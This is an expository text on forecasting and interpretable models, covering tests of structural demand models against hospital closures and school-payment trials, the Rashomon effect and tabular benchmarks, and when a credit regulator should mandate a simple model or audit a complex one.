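The econometric model can be the better one for the patients most affected and still be inaccurate. *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand* (Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson, 2021) used the same disasters to test eight econometric models that researchers and regulators have relied on, this time on the share of a closed hospital's patients who went to each of the other hospitals. All eight underpredicted the largest shifts. For every 10 percentage points more that a hospital actually gained, the prediction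 fell short by another 3.5 to 4.3 points. If one hospital took 50% of the patients and another took 20%, the models would typically have predicted a difference of 17 to 20 points instead of 30. A regulator using them could underestimate how closely two merging hospitals compete.

Part of the explanation may be that people who had chosen the closed hospital disliked travelling more than their neighbours did. Letting this dislike vary between otherwise similar patients improved the predictions by 20% to 25%. Patients may also have followed their doctors. After NYU Langone closed, many of its doctors moved to one hospital, and the models substantially underpredicted how many patients would go there. The models correctly included travel as a factor, but they left out the doctors' moves, which became important only when the hospital closed.

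### Paying families to keep children in school

A policy that nobody in the data has experienced is a harder test than a hospital closure, which removes an option people already had. The best-known example is PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor families if their children attended school, which the government introduced through a randomised trial. In 2006 Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a model of schooling and fertility using only data from before the programme began, and their forecasts of its effects were close to the trial results. *How do ex ante simulations compare with ex post evaluations?* reports that a simpler simulation method also matched the trial results well for some effects of such programmes in Mexico and Ecuador.

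Researchers can forecast how families will respond to a payment from data on families who never received it. *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (Gechter, Samii and colleagues, 2018) sets out a simple version of the reasoning, taken from Todd and Wolpin. Suppose a family has an income of n without the child's earnings, and the child could earn e. The family can spend n if the child goes to school and n + e if the child works. With a payment of g for attending school, it can spend n + g if the child goes to school and still n + e if the child works. It therefore faces the same choice as an unpaid family with an income of n + g whose child could earn e − g.

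For example, a family with an income of 1,000, a child's wage of 300 and a school payment of 100 can spend 1,100 if the child attends school and 1,300 if not. A family that is not offered the payment, but has an income of 1,100 and a child's wage of 200, has the same options. The analyst can therefore look up how many families of the second kind send their children to school. This works only if families in places with low child wages value school as much as families elsewhere do.

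Gechter and colleagues used this model and three other methods to advise an imaginary official in Morocco on which children to pay. The methods could use data from the Mexican trial and from Moroccan families who had not been paid. The researchers then scored the advice against the results of a real Moroccan trial.

They counted costs as well as benefits, since paying for a child who would have attended anyway achieves nothing. For children aged 10 or over, they calculated that a year of payments costs 15% of what a year of schooling is worth. In Mexico, payments raised enrolment among 14-year-old boys from 60% to 74%. That gain of 14 percentage points is larger than the cost, which is equivalent to about 11 points (15% of 74), so paying them is worthwhile. Among 12-year-old boys, enrolment rose from 86% to 91%. That gain of 5 points is smaller than the cost of about 14 points (15% of 91),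 so paying them is not worthwhile.

| Method | Data behind the forecast | Result in Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| Average effects by age and sex | Mexican trial | Recommended paying 13% of children and did best, by a small margin |
| Causal forest, which looks for differences in effect across many characteristics | Mexican trial | Recommended paying more children, and the extra cost exceeded the benefit |
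| Flexible structural model, based on the reasoning above | Unpaid Moroccan families | Only slightly better than paying for every child |
| Structural model with fixed equations, in which families also plan ahead | Unpaid Moroccan families | Recommended paying almost nobody and did about as well as the averages by age and sex |

The researchers think that the causal forest had picked up details of how the programme worked in Mexico, and that the flexible structural model's estimates were too volatile. The less flexible method did better in both pairs. Liang cites the study as evidence that structural models are a better guide in new places than black-box methods, but this is true of only one of the two structural models, and a simple table of averages did just as well.

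Even that structural model's success is weak evidence. The Moroccan programme was barely worth its cost for any child, so an official who ignored every model and paid nobody would have scored about the same. The comparison also covers only one pair of countries. Gechter and colleagues describe it as preliminary and had prepared data from seven programmes for a fuller test.

Maeba (2022), in *Extrapolation of Treatment Effect Estimates Across Contexts and Policies*, later tried to predict the effect of the same Moroccan payments from a trial in Malawi. The payments actually raised enrolment by 5.7 percentage points, from 89.4%. Of two standard methods that adjust for differences between the children, one predicted an effect above 20 points and the other predicted zero. A structural model fitted to the Malawian data came within 1.5 points, though the error was still statistically significant.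 But it also underestimated enrolment without payments by about 20 points, so an overseer who saw only the estimated effect would have thought the model much more accurate than it was.

Maeba got the best forecast by fitting the structural model to a different Moroccan programme, which paid families whether or not their children attended school. Its range contained the true effect, and the error for enrolment without payments fell to about 5 points. Families' views of what schooling is worth relative to the alternatives seem to have carried over between the two Moroccan programmes but not from Malawi. The Malawian trial covered girls aged 13 to 22, who mostly left school because of pregnancy or marriage. The Moroccan children were in primary school and more often left for reasons such as housework. The two Moroccan programmes may also have worked alike because the education ministry endorsed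 both and so signalled to parents that school was important.

In *From Local to Global*, Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii found a similar pattern in a much larger set of cases. They used census data from around the world to repeat one natural experiment more than 100 times, measuring how the sexes of a family's children affect whether the parents have more children and whether they work. Differences between countries mattered more than differences between individuals for predicting the effect in a new place. Matching people on their personal characteristics is therefore unlikely to be enough when a hospital or regulator borrows a model from abroad.

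### Trains, school places and games

Some structural forecasts have been very accurate. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco area in the 1970s, Daniel McFadden and his colleagues forecast that it would carry 6.3% of commuters, using data on how people already travelled. The actual figure was 6.2%, while the official forecast had been 15%. McFadden later said they had been lucky to come so close, given the margin of error.

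Parag Pathak and Peng Shi got more mixed results in Boston, which changed the list of schools each family could apply to. They published forecasts from structural models before the change and checked them afterwards. For one of the two school grades they studied, a simple rule of thumb did as well as the structural models. The main problem was that they also had to forecast who would apply, and got this wrong. When they used the applicants' true characteristics, the structural models beat the rule of thumb. An overseer deciding in advance would not have had that information, so the forecast to judge is the overall one, which includes the prediction of who would apply.

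Economic models can also look more portable than they are because researchers keep testing them on similar cases. Liang describes an experiment run with Drew Fudenberg on a model in which each player picks the best reply to an opponent assumed to choose at random. The model had predicted behaviour in existing laboratory games very well. They trained an algorithm to find new games in which it was likely to fail and recruited people to play them, and the model predicted their choices poorly. In related work, they looked at games that a flexible predictor got right and the model got wrong, and noticed that players were avoiding risk. Adding risk aversion to the model made it as accurate as the flexible predictor, and the improvement held in later data on other games.

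### Predictors trained on many settings

Most of these comparisons put flexible predictors at a disadvantage by training them on a single setting. When Andrews and colleagues trained the models on three groups of subjects instead of one, the gap between prospect theory and the random forest narrowed. The additional groups had seen different lotteries, so fewer of the test lotteries were unlike any in the training data.

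In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues took Llama 3.1, Meta's large pretrained language model, and trained it further on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than established psychological models in almost every experiment. It still outperformed them when the researchers changed the story around a task, and when they added a third option to a type of task that had only two in the training data.

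These tests weaken the general claim that flexible predictors fail under new conditions, but they do not show that Centaur understands the tasks as people do. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions, Centaur still outperformed the psychological models in two of the four tasks they examined. It may therefore rely partly on regularities in people's sequences of choices, such as a habit of repeating the last one, which would be little help in forecasting how people respond to a new rule. All of these experiments also used laboratory tasks, in which participants had no reason to change their behaviour because of a policy.

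### How large must a change be before structure pays?

No single threshold applies everywhere, but two of these studies show roughly where structural models start to predict better. In the hospital data, the flexible predictors stayed ahead until the closure removed the option that about half of similar patients would have chosen, and they were still clearly better when that share was above 30%. Many changes that feel drastic to the people involved will fall short of the one-half threshold.

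In the lottery data, the range of the training cases mattered most. Three of the 44 groups had seen only one pair of prizes, with varying probabilities. When the random forest was trained on one of these groups, its error in other groups averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times when it was trained on any of the remaining groups. Andrews and colleagues could predict much of this difference from the lotteries alone, without data on how people valued them. Before a model goes into use, an overseer can similarly compare the cases it was trained on with the cases it will be used on.

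No such threshold applies to a policy with no counterpart in the records, such as the safety regulator's fines. A policy like that needs a structural model or a pilot. Maeba's results suggest that the model will be more reliable if the analyst fits it to a related policy in the same place than to the same policy in a very different place.

Simplicity alone is no reason to expect a model's predictions to hold up better when conditions change. If transplant centres became choosier about the kinds of kidney they already see, XGBoost and the single decision tree would both go wrong, because both were trained on the centres' past decisions. If a new way of preserving organs brought in kidneys from donors older than any in the records, both models would treat them like kidneys from the oldest donors in the records. Neither model represents why a centre refuses a kidney. A clinician could notice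 the problem more easily with the tree, which may be a good reason to prefer it.

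## How much accuracy does an interpretable model give up in familiar conditions?

The single decision tree for kidneys was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that such gaps are often close to zero for data in tables.

Some of Cynthia Rudin's evidence in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* comes from her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the models to find faults in the data and then correcting them. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use for bail and parole, needs more than 130 inputs. In data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well. This is weak evidence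 about complex models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and its secret formula may be fairly simple. The credit-scoring company FICO provided a better test in 2018, when it ran a contest to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well as the black boxes.

A model with many inputs can also lose accuracy once people start using it. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 3% for a form with three entries.

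### Why a simple model can match a complex one

Very different models often fit the same data almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model f, within some broad class, that comes within a small margin ε of the best:

error of f ≤ lowest error + ε

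If the Rashomon set is large and varied, it is likely to contain a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which such a model must exist. The main one is that simple models can closely approximate complex ones. A large Rashomon set can then contain a complex model and all the models similar to it, including a simpler one.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, traces large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning that cases with identical inputs can turn out differently. A small calculation shows how noise narrows the gap between models. Suppose that without any noise a complex model would be right 98% of the time and a simple one 90%. Now let chance reverse 30% of the outcomes. A model that used to be right with probability a is now right with probability

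0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a

This is 69.2% for the complex model and 66% for the simple one, so a gap of 8 points has shrunk to 3.2.

Noise also affects training, because a flexible model fitted to noisy data tends to learn chance patterns that will not recur. Analysts therefore do better if they restrict themselves to simpler models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) examined decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets and found that simpler classes had a larger share of models nearly as good as the best in the class. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) extends the argument, concluding that an even simpler class probably contains models of about the same accuracy. But a large share is only weak evidence for this, because many shallow trees may come close to the best shallow tree while all of them fall well short of a good random forest.

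Even if an accurate simple model exists, someone has to find it. One method is to search for the model that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the search adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the cases. Such searches used to take far too long, but Rudin reports that current algorithms can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes. She thinks Breiman believed that accuracy required complexity partly because these searches were impractical at the time. The simple models he knew were linear regressions and trees from his own 1984 method, which chooses one split at a time without checking whether a different tree would be better overall.

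Because of the Rashomon effect, choosing an interpretable model sacrifices little accuracy, but the same effect makes these models unreliable guides to causes. For example, the readable equations for drugs A and B all fitted the hospital's records equally well, so a good fit could not show which equation had the causes right. Breiman used this point to criticize statisticians who inferred causes from their fitted equations. Rudin agrees, and recommends using interpretable models for prediction and other methods for investigating causes.

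### Where the argument stops working

Images and text have much less noise. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so mistakes in recognizing it aren't due to chance, and better models can become nearly perfect. A single pixel also means nothing by itself, so short rules have no meaningful features to use. Rudin accepts that enormous neural networks dominate both fields. Her earlier paper describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow, and are about as accurate as ordinary networks. People can follow the comparison, but not the network layers that prepare it.

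Simple models can also do poorly on tabular data if the outcome depends on many inputs in combination. Suppose that a machine fails whenever an odd number of its three switches is on. Knowing the position of one or two switches does not help to predict a failure, so a model that adds up the effects of single switches and pairs does no better than chance. A decision tree with eight endpoints is always right, but with ten switches the tree needs 1,024 endpoints, too many for anyone to understand as a whole. Learning such a pattern also takes a lot of data, so a gap between simple and complex models may show up in a large dataset but not in a small one.

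### What the benchmarks found

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive comparison of interpretable models so far. They took the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection of datasets, and removed synthetic and unsuitable ones, leaving 137 datasets for predicting a quantity and 79 for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. They tuned 16 methods on separate validation data and tested them on cases held back from training. They limited decision trees to six splits in a row to keep them readable.

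When predicting quantities, the methods fell into clear tiers of accuracy. The explainable boosting machine, which came first, learns a curve for each input and sometimes a surface for a pair of inputs, then adds them up, so a person can look at each curve separately. In a linear model, predicted risk changes by the same amount with every year of age, whereas a curve can rise steeply after 70. Three methods formed the next tier, including symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Linear models, decision trees and a method based on the most similar past cases came last. The gaps were largest when the true relation was far from a straight line, and they nearly vanished when a single input was closely related to the outcome.

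The yes-or-no datasets showed no such order. The explainable boosting machine had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a crude method, did badly, but the others overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues could not predict from a dataset's features which would do best. They advise trying several. An overseer should therefore be wary of a vendor who shows that a complex model beats just one interpretable model, particularly a plain linear regression.

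The study included no complex models, so it cannot show how much accuracy interpretable models give up. The most useful source on that question is a family of benchmarks that began with *TabArena*, by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025). They inspected 1,053 datasets from earlier research and judged only 51 suitable. In their first results, neural networks had caught up with boosted trees when the analyst averaged many tuned versions. On small datasets, pretrained models were ahead. These models are trained on a huge number of other tables, often artificial ones, and can then predict outcomes in a new table from its labelled rows without further training.

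By October 2026 pretrained models led on larger collections too. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, published results for 41 methods on BeyondArena, a collection of 142 datasets. One column gives the average percentage by which a method's error would fall if the analyst switched to whichever method was best on each dataset:

| Method | Predicting categories (98 datasets) | Predicting quantities (44 datasets) |
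|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, the top-ranked pretrained model | 10% | 4% |
| CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, tuned | 21% | 9% |
| Linear model, tuned | 32% | 25% |

If the best method for predicting a category had an error of 10, these averages would correspond to roughly 13 for CatBoost and 15 for the linear model. The benchmark's ratings imply that CatBoost would beat the linear model on about 80% of the category datasets and 92% of the others, but they don't measure how large each win is.

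These figures probably overstate how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up in familiar conditions. The linear model was the only easily readable method of the 41, and the Penn study shows that more accurate readable methods exist, at least for predicting quantities. BeyondArena also tests some models on later periods or new groups, so part of the gap may come from changed conditions.

Even so, the figures count against Rudin's statement that complex neural networks cannot noticeably improve results on noisy problems. *TabTune* (2025) reports that pretrained models are 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.854 for one pretrained model and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 datasets. Scores at this level suggest that many of the datasets are noisy. The accuracy given up by using an interpretable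 model depends on the best alternative, so it can increase even if the interpretable model stays the same. A hospital that compared its scorecard with XGBoost in 2023 would need to repeat the comparison now.

Interpretable models have also improved. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network designed to be readable. The network beat older interpretable models on nearly all of the test datasets. It matched XGBoost on two and did slightly worse on four.

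A direct comparison on a large medical dataset found almost no gap in accuracy between interpretable and complex models. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) used a US health survey of 442,067 people to predict who had ever had a heart attack. The explainable boosting machine reached an AUC of 0.843, compared with 0.844 for both CatBoost and the best pretrained model, and 0.841 for logistic regression. Earlier studies had included a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan as inputs, both of which often follow a heart attack. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models. A large dataset therefore does not give complex models an advantage unless it also contains complicated patterns.

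### What a small gap is worth

In a US bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues trained boosted trees on New York City cases to predict who would miss a court date. They estimated that the court could use these predictions to cut missed dates by up to 25% while jailing the same number of people, or to jail up to 42% fewer people with no more missed dates.

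A complex model's gains over judges do not show that the court needs one, because a simple rule may achieve similar gains. In 2020, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and colleagues tested a rule that gives points for a defendant's age and past failures to appear, which a judge can add up without a computer. On their own bail data, the rule did about as well as a random forest that used all the recorded information, and both did much better than the judges. The researchers found similar results for simple rules in 22 other domains.

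Both teams had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which no record shows. Kleinberg's team relied on differences in leniency among judges who see similar defendants. If the estimates are roughly right, a court gets most of the benefit from any decent model, but the remainder can still matter in a large system. Suppose that defendants miss 15,000 court dates a year, that a complex model would prevent 25% of these, and that a simple rule would achieve nine-tenths as much. Choosing the simple rule, which every defendant can check, would mean 375 more missed dates a year than using the complex model.

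Banks may have more to gain from accuracy. In 2021, Andrés Alonso and José Manuel Carbó, economists at the Bank of Spain, compared models that predict loan defaults, using data on loans from a large Spanish bank. They estimated that the bank would need 12.4% to 17% less regulatory capital if it used XGBoost instead of Lasso, a form of logistic regression that drops less useful inputs. Regulatory capital is the shareholders' money a bank must keep to absorb losses.

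The saving arises because required capital rises with a borrower's probability of default, but less than proportionally. For a mortgage with default probability p, where the bank loses a share L of the loan if the borrower defaults, the international Basel formula is

capital per unit lent = L × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + 3.09 × √0.15) / √0.85) − p]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let L be 20%. A crude model that gives every borrower a 3% chance of default leads to capital of €3.98 per €100 lent. A sharper model might give half the borrowers a 1% chance and the other half 5%. The capital is then €2.00 for the first half and €5.27 for the second, an average of €3.64. The expected number of defaults is the same, but the bank needs about 9% less capital.

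A supervisor should not count this saving as a pure gain, because the bank will have less capital to absorb losses if XGBoost has sorted the borrowers wrongly. An interpretable model may also achieve part of the saving. The interpretable model that won a prize in the FICO contest was additive, with a separate curve for each input, which makes it more flexible than the linear model that Alonso and Carbó used for comparison.

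### Rare and severe cases

All these figures are averages, and an average can look good even when a model fails in the cases that matter most. Suppose a hospital uses two models to screen the same 10,000 prescriptions, 20 of which would kill the patient. One model makes 500 errors and the other makes 510, so their accuracy is 95.0% and 94.9%. If the second model's ten extra errors are all failures to catch lethal prescriptions, it misses ten more of the 20 than the first.

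Methods that reward simplicity can cause this kind of loss. In the search described above, with λ at 0.01, a new rule must correct at least 1% of cases. A rule that catches all 20 lethal prescriptions corrects only 0.2%, so the search leaves it out. The analyst can prevent this by giving severe errors more weight. If each lethal prescription counts as much as 100 ordinary ones, the same rule easily meets the 1% threshold. Complex models can miss rare cases too, since standard training also weights every error equally.

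Such losses are hard to test for because there are so few cases. If one model catches 18 of the 20 lethal prescriptions and the other catches 14, the difference could well be due to chance. To tell which model was safer, the hospital would need to pool records from several years or other hospitals, or write realistic test cases.

Averages can also hide failures in large groups. In the heart attack study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues set a single cut-off to catch about 85% of past heart attacks overall. With the explainable boosting machine, it caught 89.0% of past heart attacks in men but only 75.4% in women. XGBoost had almost the same gap, so choosing the complex model would not have helped. The researchers could see in the readable model that sex affected its predictions partly in combination with age, general health and smoking, and they almost closed the gap by editing those terms. But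 separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well for both models, and setting them didn't require reading either model. Each repair wrongly flagged slightly more people who had never had a heart attack.

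## When should a regulator require a simple model instead of auditing a complex one?

The accuracy comparisons so far assume that a model's builder and its overseer want the same thing from it, but often they don't. A bank may care less than its regulator about losses in a recession, and a hospital that earns money from each test may be content with a model that recommends too many. Misalignment is a gap between what the builder wants or the model optimizes for and what the overseer wants. It gives a regulator another reason to require a simple model, which the regulator can read in full and change wherever it looks wrong. The other option is to allow a complex model and audit a summary of it. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, worked out when each policy is better.

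### What the regulator can see and control

In their theory, a lender builds a model that scores applicants for credit, and wants the scores to predict repayment with the lowest possible average squared error. The regulator prefers different scores. It may care only about accuracy in a recession, for example, or want a smaller gap between ethnic groups. The lender's model has too many parameters for anyone to read, so the regulator relies on a simple summary called an explainer, here a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables. If the explainer covers late payments and card limits, the regulator learns how scores vary with those two variables and nothing about the rest of the model.

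The regulator moves first and sets the values that the explainer's coefficients must take. The lender then trains the most accurate model that complies. Its best response is to obey on the visible variables and otherwise keep the model it wanted anyway:

final score = part fixed by the regulator + remainder of the lender's preferred model

Suppose an employer audits a hiring manager's model in this way and asks only how scores depend on having a degree. The employer then controls the effect of a degree completely, but the manager still decides how much a gap in someone's work history counts. If women have more gaps, the model can put them at a disadvantage.

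Under the alternative policy, the lender may use only a linear formula with a few variables, and the regulator sets every coefficient. This removes the misalignment, but it also discards all the information in the variables the formula leaves out.

To compare the policies, write L(x) for the lender's ideal score for an applicant with characteristics x, and R(x) for the regulator's. Let S be the variables in the explainer and T the variables in the simple model. If the two parties care about the same population but want different scores, auditing is better for the regulator exactly when

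min over b of E[(L(x) − R(x) − b·x_S)²] < min over b of E[(R(x) − b·x_T)²]

E is the average over applicants, and b stands for the coefficients that minimise it. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the explainer fails to capture, and the right side is the part of the regulator's own target that the simple model fails to capture. So the regulator should audit if the disagreement is easier to summarise than its own target, and otherwise require the simple model.

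Suppose the regulator can see or use only one of a set of unrelated variables, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Leaving out a variable with a coefficient of c then adds c² to the average squared error.

Suppose the regulator wants the score 3x₁ + 2x₂ and the lender wants to add x₃. If the regulator audits x₃ and requires its coefficient to be 0, the lender's score becomes 3x₁ + 2x₂ and the error is 0. If the regulator instead requires a simple model with one variable, the best one is 3x₁, which leaves an error of 2² = 4. If the regulator does neither, adding x₃ causes an error of only 1, so this regulator would do better to leave the lender alone than to require a simple model.

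Now suppose the regulator wants 3x₁ + x₂ and the lender wants to add 2x₂ + 2x₃. Auditing x₂ leaves the unwanted 2x₃ in place, and auditing x₃ leaves the unwanted 2x₂, so the error is 4 either way. The simple model is again 3x₁, but this time it is better because it leaves out only x₂, for an error of 1.

The result depends on which summaries the regulator can ask for. When the lender adds 2x₂ + 2x₃, the disagreement is a multiple of x₂ + x₃, so a regulator that could audit how scores vary with that sum would need only one number to remove the error. It could also combine the two policies by banning x₃ and auditing x₂, which again leaves exactly 3x₁ + x₂. Blattner and colleagues accept that a combination can improve on either policy alone but think it may be unrealistic. That seems too pessimistic for cases like this one, since regulators already ban particular inputs.

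The paper concludes that restricting complexity is a mistake unless the misalignment between the regulator and the lender is about as large and complicated as the regulator's whole target. If they agree on most of what makes a good borrower, auditing will usually be better.

### Targeted and general explainers

Standard explainers show the variables that account for most of a model's behaviour. When the lender adds only x₃, a standard explainer would show x₁, which has the largest effect on the score. But the two parties agree about x₁, so the regulator would find nothing to correct and the error would stay at 1. A targeted explainer shows the variables that best capture the disagreement, in this case x₃.

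The difference matters most when the regulator is concerned about fairness. Suppose that it subtracts a penalty of λ times the gap between the average scores of the majority and the minority. Let m be the majority's share of applicants, and g(x) the probability that someone with characteristics x belongs to the majority. The regulator's ideal score is then

R(x) = L(x) − λ / (2m(1 − m)) × (g(x) − m)

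With a majority share of 80% and λ at 0.032, the fraction is 0.1. The regulator wants to add 0.08 to the score of someone whose file clearly shows they belong to the minority, and subtract 0.02 from the score of someone who clearly belongs to the majority. The disagreement depends only on g(x), so the best explainer shows the variables that predict group membership, even if they predict repayment poorly.

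Comparing auditing with a simple model is even easier if the regulator knows each applicant's group. The regulator can then check the average score in each group and require the gap it wants between them. That gap captures the regulator's whole disagreement with the lender, and auditing is better than any simple model that misses the regulator's target. This holds even if the lender's model never uses group membership.

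### The credit-card test

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on the credit files of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. They used 80% of the files to train models that predict default within two years, and tested them on the rest. The complex model was XGBoost with 518 variables, and the simple model was a linear formula with five. Each explainer also covered five variables. The researchers inferred each person's ethnic group from their name and address, and did not use it in the scores.

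Everyone with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 85% was approved. The table shows, for each model, how much more often the majority was approved than the minority, and how much of the variation in repayment the model explained. The second figure is calculated from the squared errors in the paper.

| Model | Approval gap, in percentage points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.5 | 28% |
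| Complex, general explainer | 0.9 | 21% |
| Complex, targeted explainer | 0.0 | 21% |
| Simple, lender sets the coefficients | 1.8 | 15% |
| Simple, regulator sets the coefficients | 1.0 | 12% |

According to the paper's introduction, the simple model narrows the gap by only 1.0 point, but the paper's results show that 1.0 point is the gap that remains. The simple model therefore removes more than three-quarters of the gap, and its main weakness is poor accuracy. With a targeted explainer, the complex model has a smaller gap and higher accuracy than the simple one.

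The general explainer mostly showed variables about past late payments and debts in collection. The targeted explainer also showed variables about credit use and access, such as people's average card limit and whether they pay off their balance in full. These variables predict default less well but group membership better.

Under auditing, the lender's model lost about a quarter of its explanatory power. The researchers describe this loss as small, but the model then explained only 21% of the variation, no more than a single commercial credit score explained by itself. Part of the loss reflects how much the imagined regulator cared about equality. The researchers set its penalty for inequality so high that the regulator's own ideal complex model had no correlation with group membership. The loss would have been smaller under a regulator with milder preferences.

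The simple model was also limited to five variables. A linear model with all 518 explained 26% of the variation, nearly as much as XGBoost, so most of the simple model's disadvantage came from that limit rather than from the ban on complicated patterns. Auditing still did better when the researchers allowed ten or twenty variables. But they did not test more accurate readable models, such as the explainable boosting machine, so a regulator cannot use this test to choose between one of those and an audited XGBoost.

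In a second test, the regulator cared only about accuracy in a recession, while the lender gave recessions a weight of 20%. The researchers had no data from an actual recession, so they took another 50,000 people who had recently been refused a card and assumed that all of them would default in a recession and none would otherwise. In the imagined recession, the unaudited complex model had an average squared error of 0.178, slightly worse than the 0.175 of the regulator's simple model. Auditing cut the complex model's error to about 0.156. So on this measure, a regulator can do worse with an unaudited complex model than with a simple one. At the 85% cut-off, however, the unaudited model made better decisions than the simple one. It approved 64.8% of the people who would default in the recession, compared with 67.7% for the simple model, and slightly more of those who would repay.

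The targeted explainer was barely better than the general one here, because the variables that predict default in normal times also identify most of the people at risk in a recession. In such cases, a regulator that is unsure how to target its audit loses little by using the general explainer. It loses more when the variables behind the disagreement differ from the main variables behind the score, as they did in the fairness test.

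### What an audit requires

To choose a targeted explainer, a regulator has to know where its aims differ from the lender's and which coefficients to demand. The researchers found these coefficients by training the regulator's ideal XGBoost model on the same data as the lender's, and a real regulator would need similar data and skills. A simple-model policy has the same problem, because the regulator has to set the coefficients there too. When the lender set them, the approval gap was 1.8 points instead of 1.0, so requiring only a simple model leaves some of the misalignment in place.

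The explainer must also accurately summarize the model the lender actually uses. Two popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, feed a model artificial cases and track how its output changes. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed that a builder could exploit this with a model that discriminated by race on real cases but switched to a harmless rule whenever a case looked artificial, so the explanations didn't reveal the discrimination. A regulator can defeat this trick if it runs the regression on real applicants' scores itself, but it then needs access to the lender's working model and records.

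This kind of access helps the regulator but does little for applicants. *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls it audit transparency and distinguishes it from operational transparency, which is openness towards the people a system evaluates. A rejected applicant can check a decision by hand if the lender publishes a five-variable formula, but not if an audit stays between the lender and the regulator. The comparison of squared errors leaves out the benefit of letting applicants check decisions, so a regulator that values it should accept a somewhat less accurate simple model than the theory recommends.

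The choice between requiring a simple model and auditing a complex one depends partly on the cost of checking. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) points out that a regulator can cheaply confirm that a model belongs to a fixed class, such as simple formulas. Judging whether a particular trained model is acceptable in light of its training data costs much more. If an audit would reduce errors only slightly, a regulator with a small budget may reasonably prefer the simple model.

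The regulator could skip both policies and fine lenders for bad results, which are easy to observe but depend partly on luck. A careful lender can suffer many defaults in a recession that nobody predicted, and if it expects a fine for them, it will turn away good borrowers. Gillis and colleagues argue that inspecting a trained model before the lender starts using it can be worthwhile even when it costs more than checking results, because it lets the regulator judge the lender's own choices. Inspecting models only after something goes wrong could also save money and may be acceptable for credit cards, but it is a poor policy where a single failure could do irreversible harm.

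### When only the population differs

The condition above applies when the two parties want different scores for the same people. A vendor and a hospital may instead agree on how to score every patient but care about different mixes of patients. Blattner and colleagues prove that a complex model then needs no audit, and that any real restriction on complexity makes both sides worse off.

An example shows why simplicity does harm here. Suppose that a patient's risk of some disease is 5%, plus 5 percentage points for high blood pressure and 20 for a heart condition. Among the vendor's patients, half of those with high blood pressure have a heart condition, and none of those without it do. A model that uses only blood pressure will predict a risk of 5 + 5 + 10 = 20% for everyone with high blood pressure. If only a tenth of such patients at the hospital have a heart condition, their average risk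 is 12%. A model that includes both variables predicts the correct risk in both populations. The simple model attributes part of the heart condition's effect to blood pressure, and the size of that part depends on how often the two occur together, which differs between the populations.

The proof assumes unlimited data. In practice, the vendor may have records of 2,000 patients, of whom ten are over 85. If a third of the hospital's patients are over 85, the model's predictions for them rest on those ten. Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore this problem. A flexible model makes additional errors when it has little data, and these count against auditing. When the lender adds only x₃, the additional errors would have to exceed 4 for the simple model to be better. Errors that large are unlikely with 240,000 training files but quite possible with 300.

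The proof also requires every kind of patient at the hospital to appear in the vendor's data. If some do not, the complex model was not trained on patients like them and may fail badly, as random forests did on new kinds of lottery. The result also does not hold if patients at the hospital have different risks from patients with identical records in the vendor's data, perhaps because their doctors record diagnoses differently.

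### Can simplicity make decisions less fair?

In the credit-card test, the regulator's simple model was fairer but less accurate than the unaudited complex model. Simplicity does not always make a model fairer, because *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proved that for one broad class of simple rules, there is always a more complex rule that is both fairer and more accurate.

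Suppose applicants come from an advantaged group and a disadvantaged group. Applicants with the same characteristics are equally qualified regardless of group, but fewer people in the disadvantaged group have the characteristics that go with high qualifications. A simple rule, such as a decision tree, sorts applicants into cells by fixing some characteristics and ignoring others, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score. The rule then admits applicants in order from the highest score down. Its efficiency is the average qualification of those admitted, and its equity is the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group.

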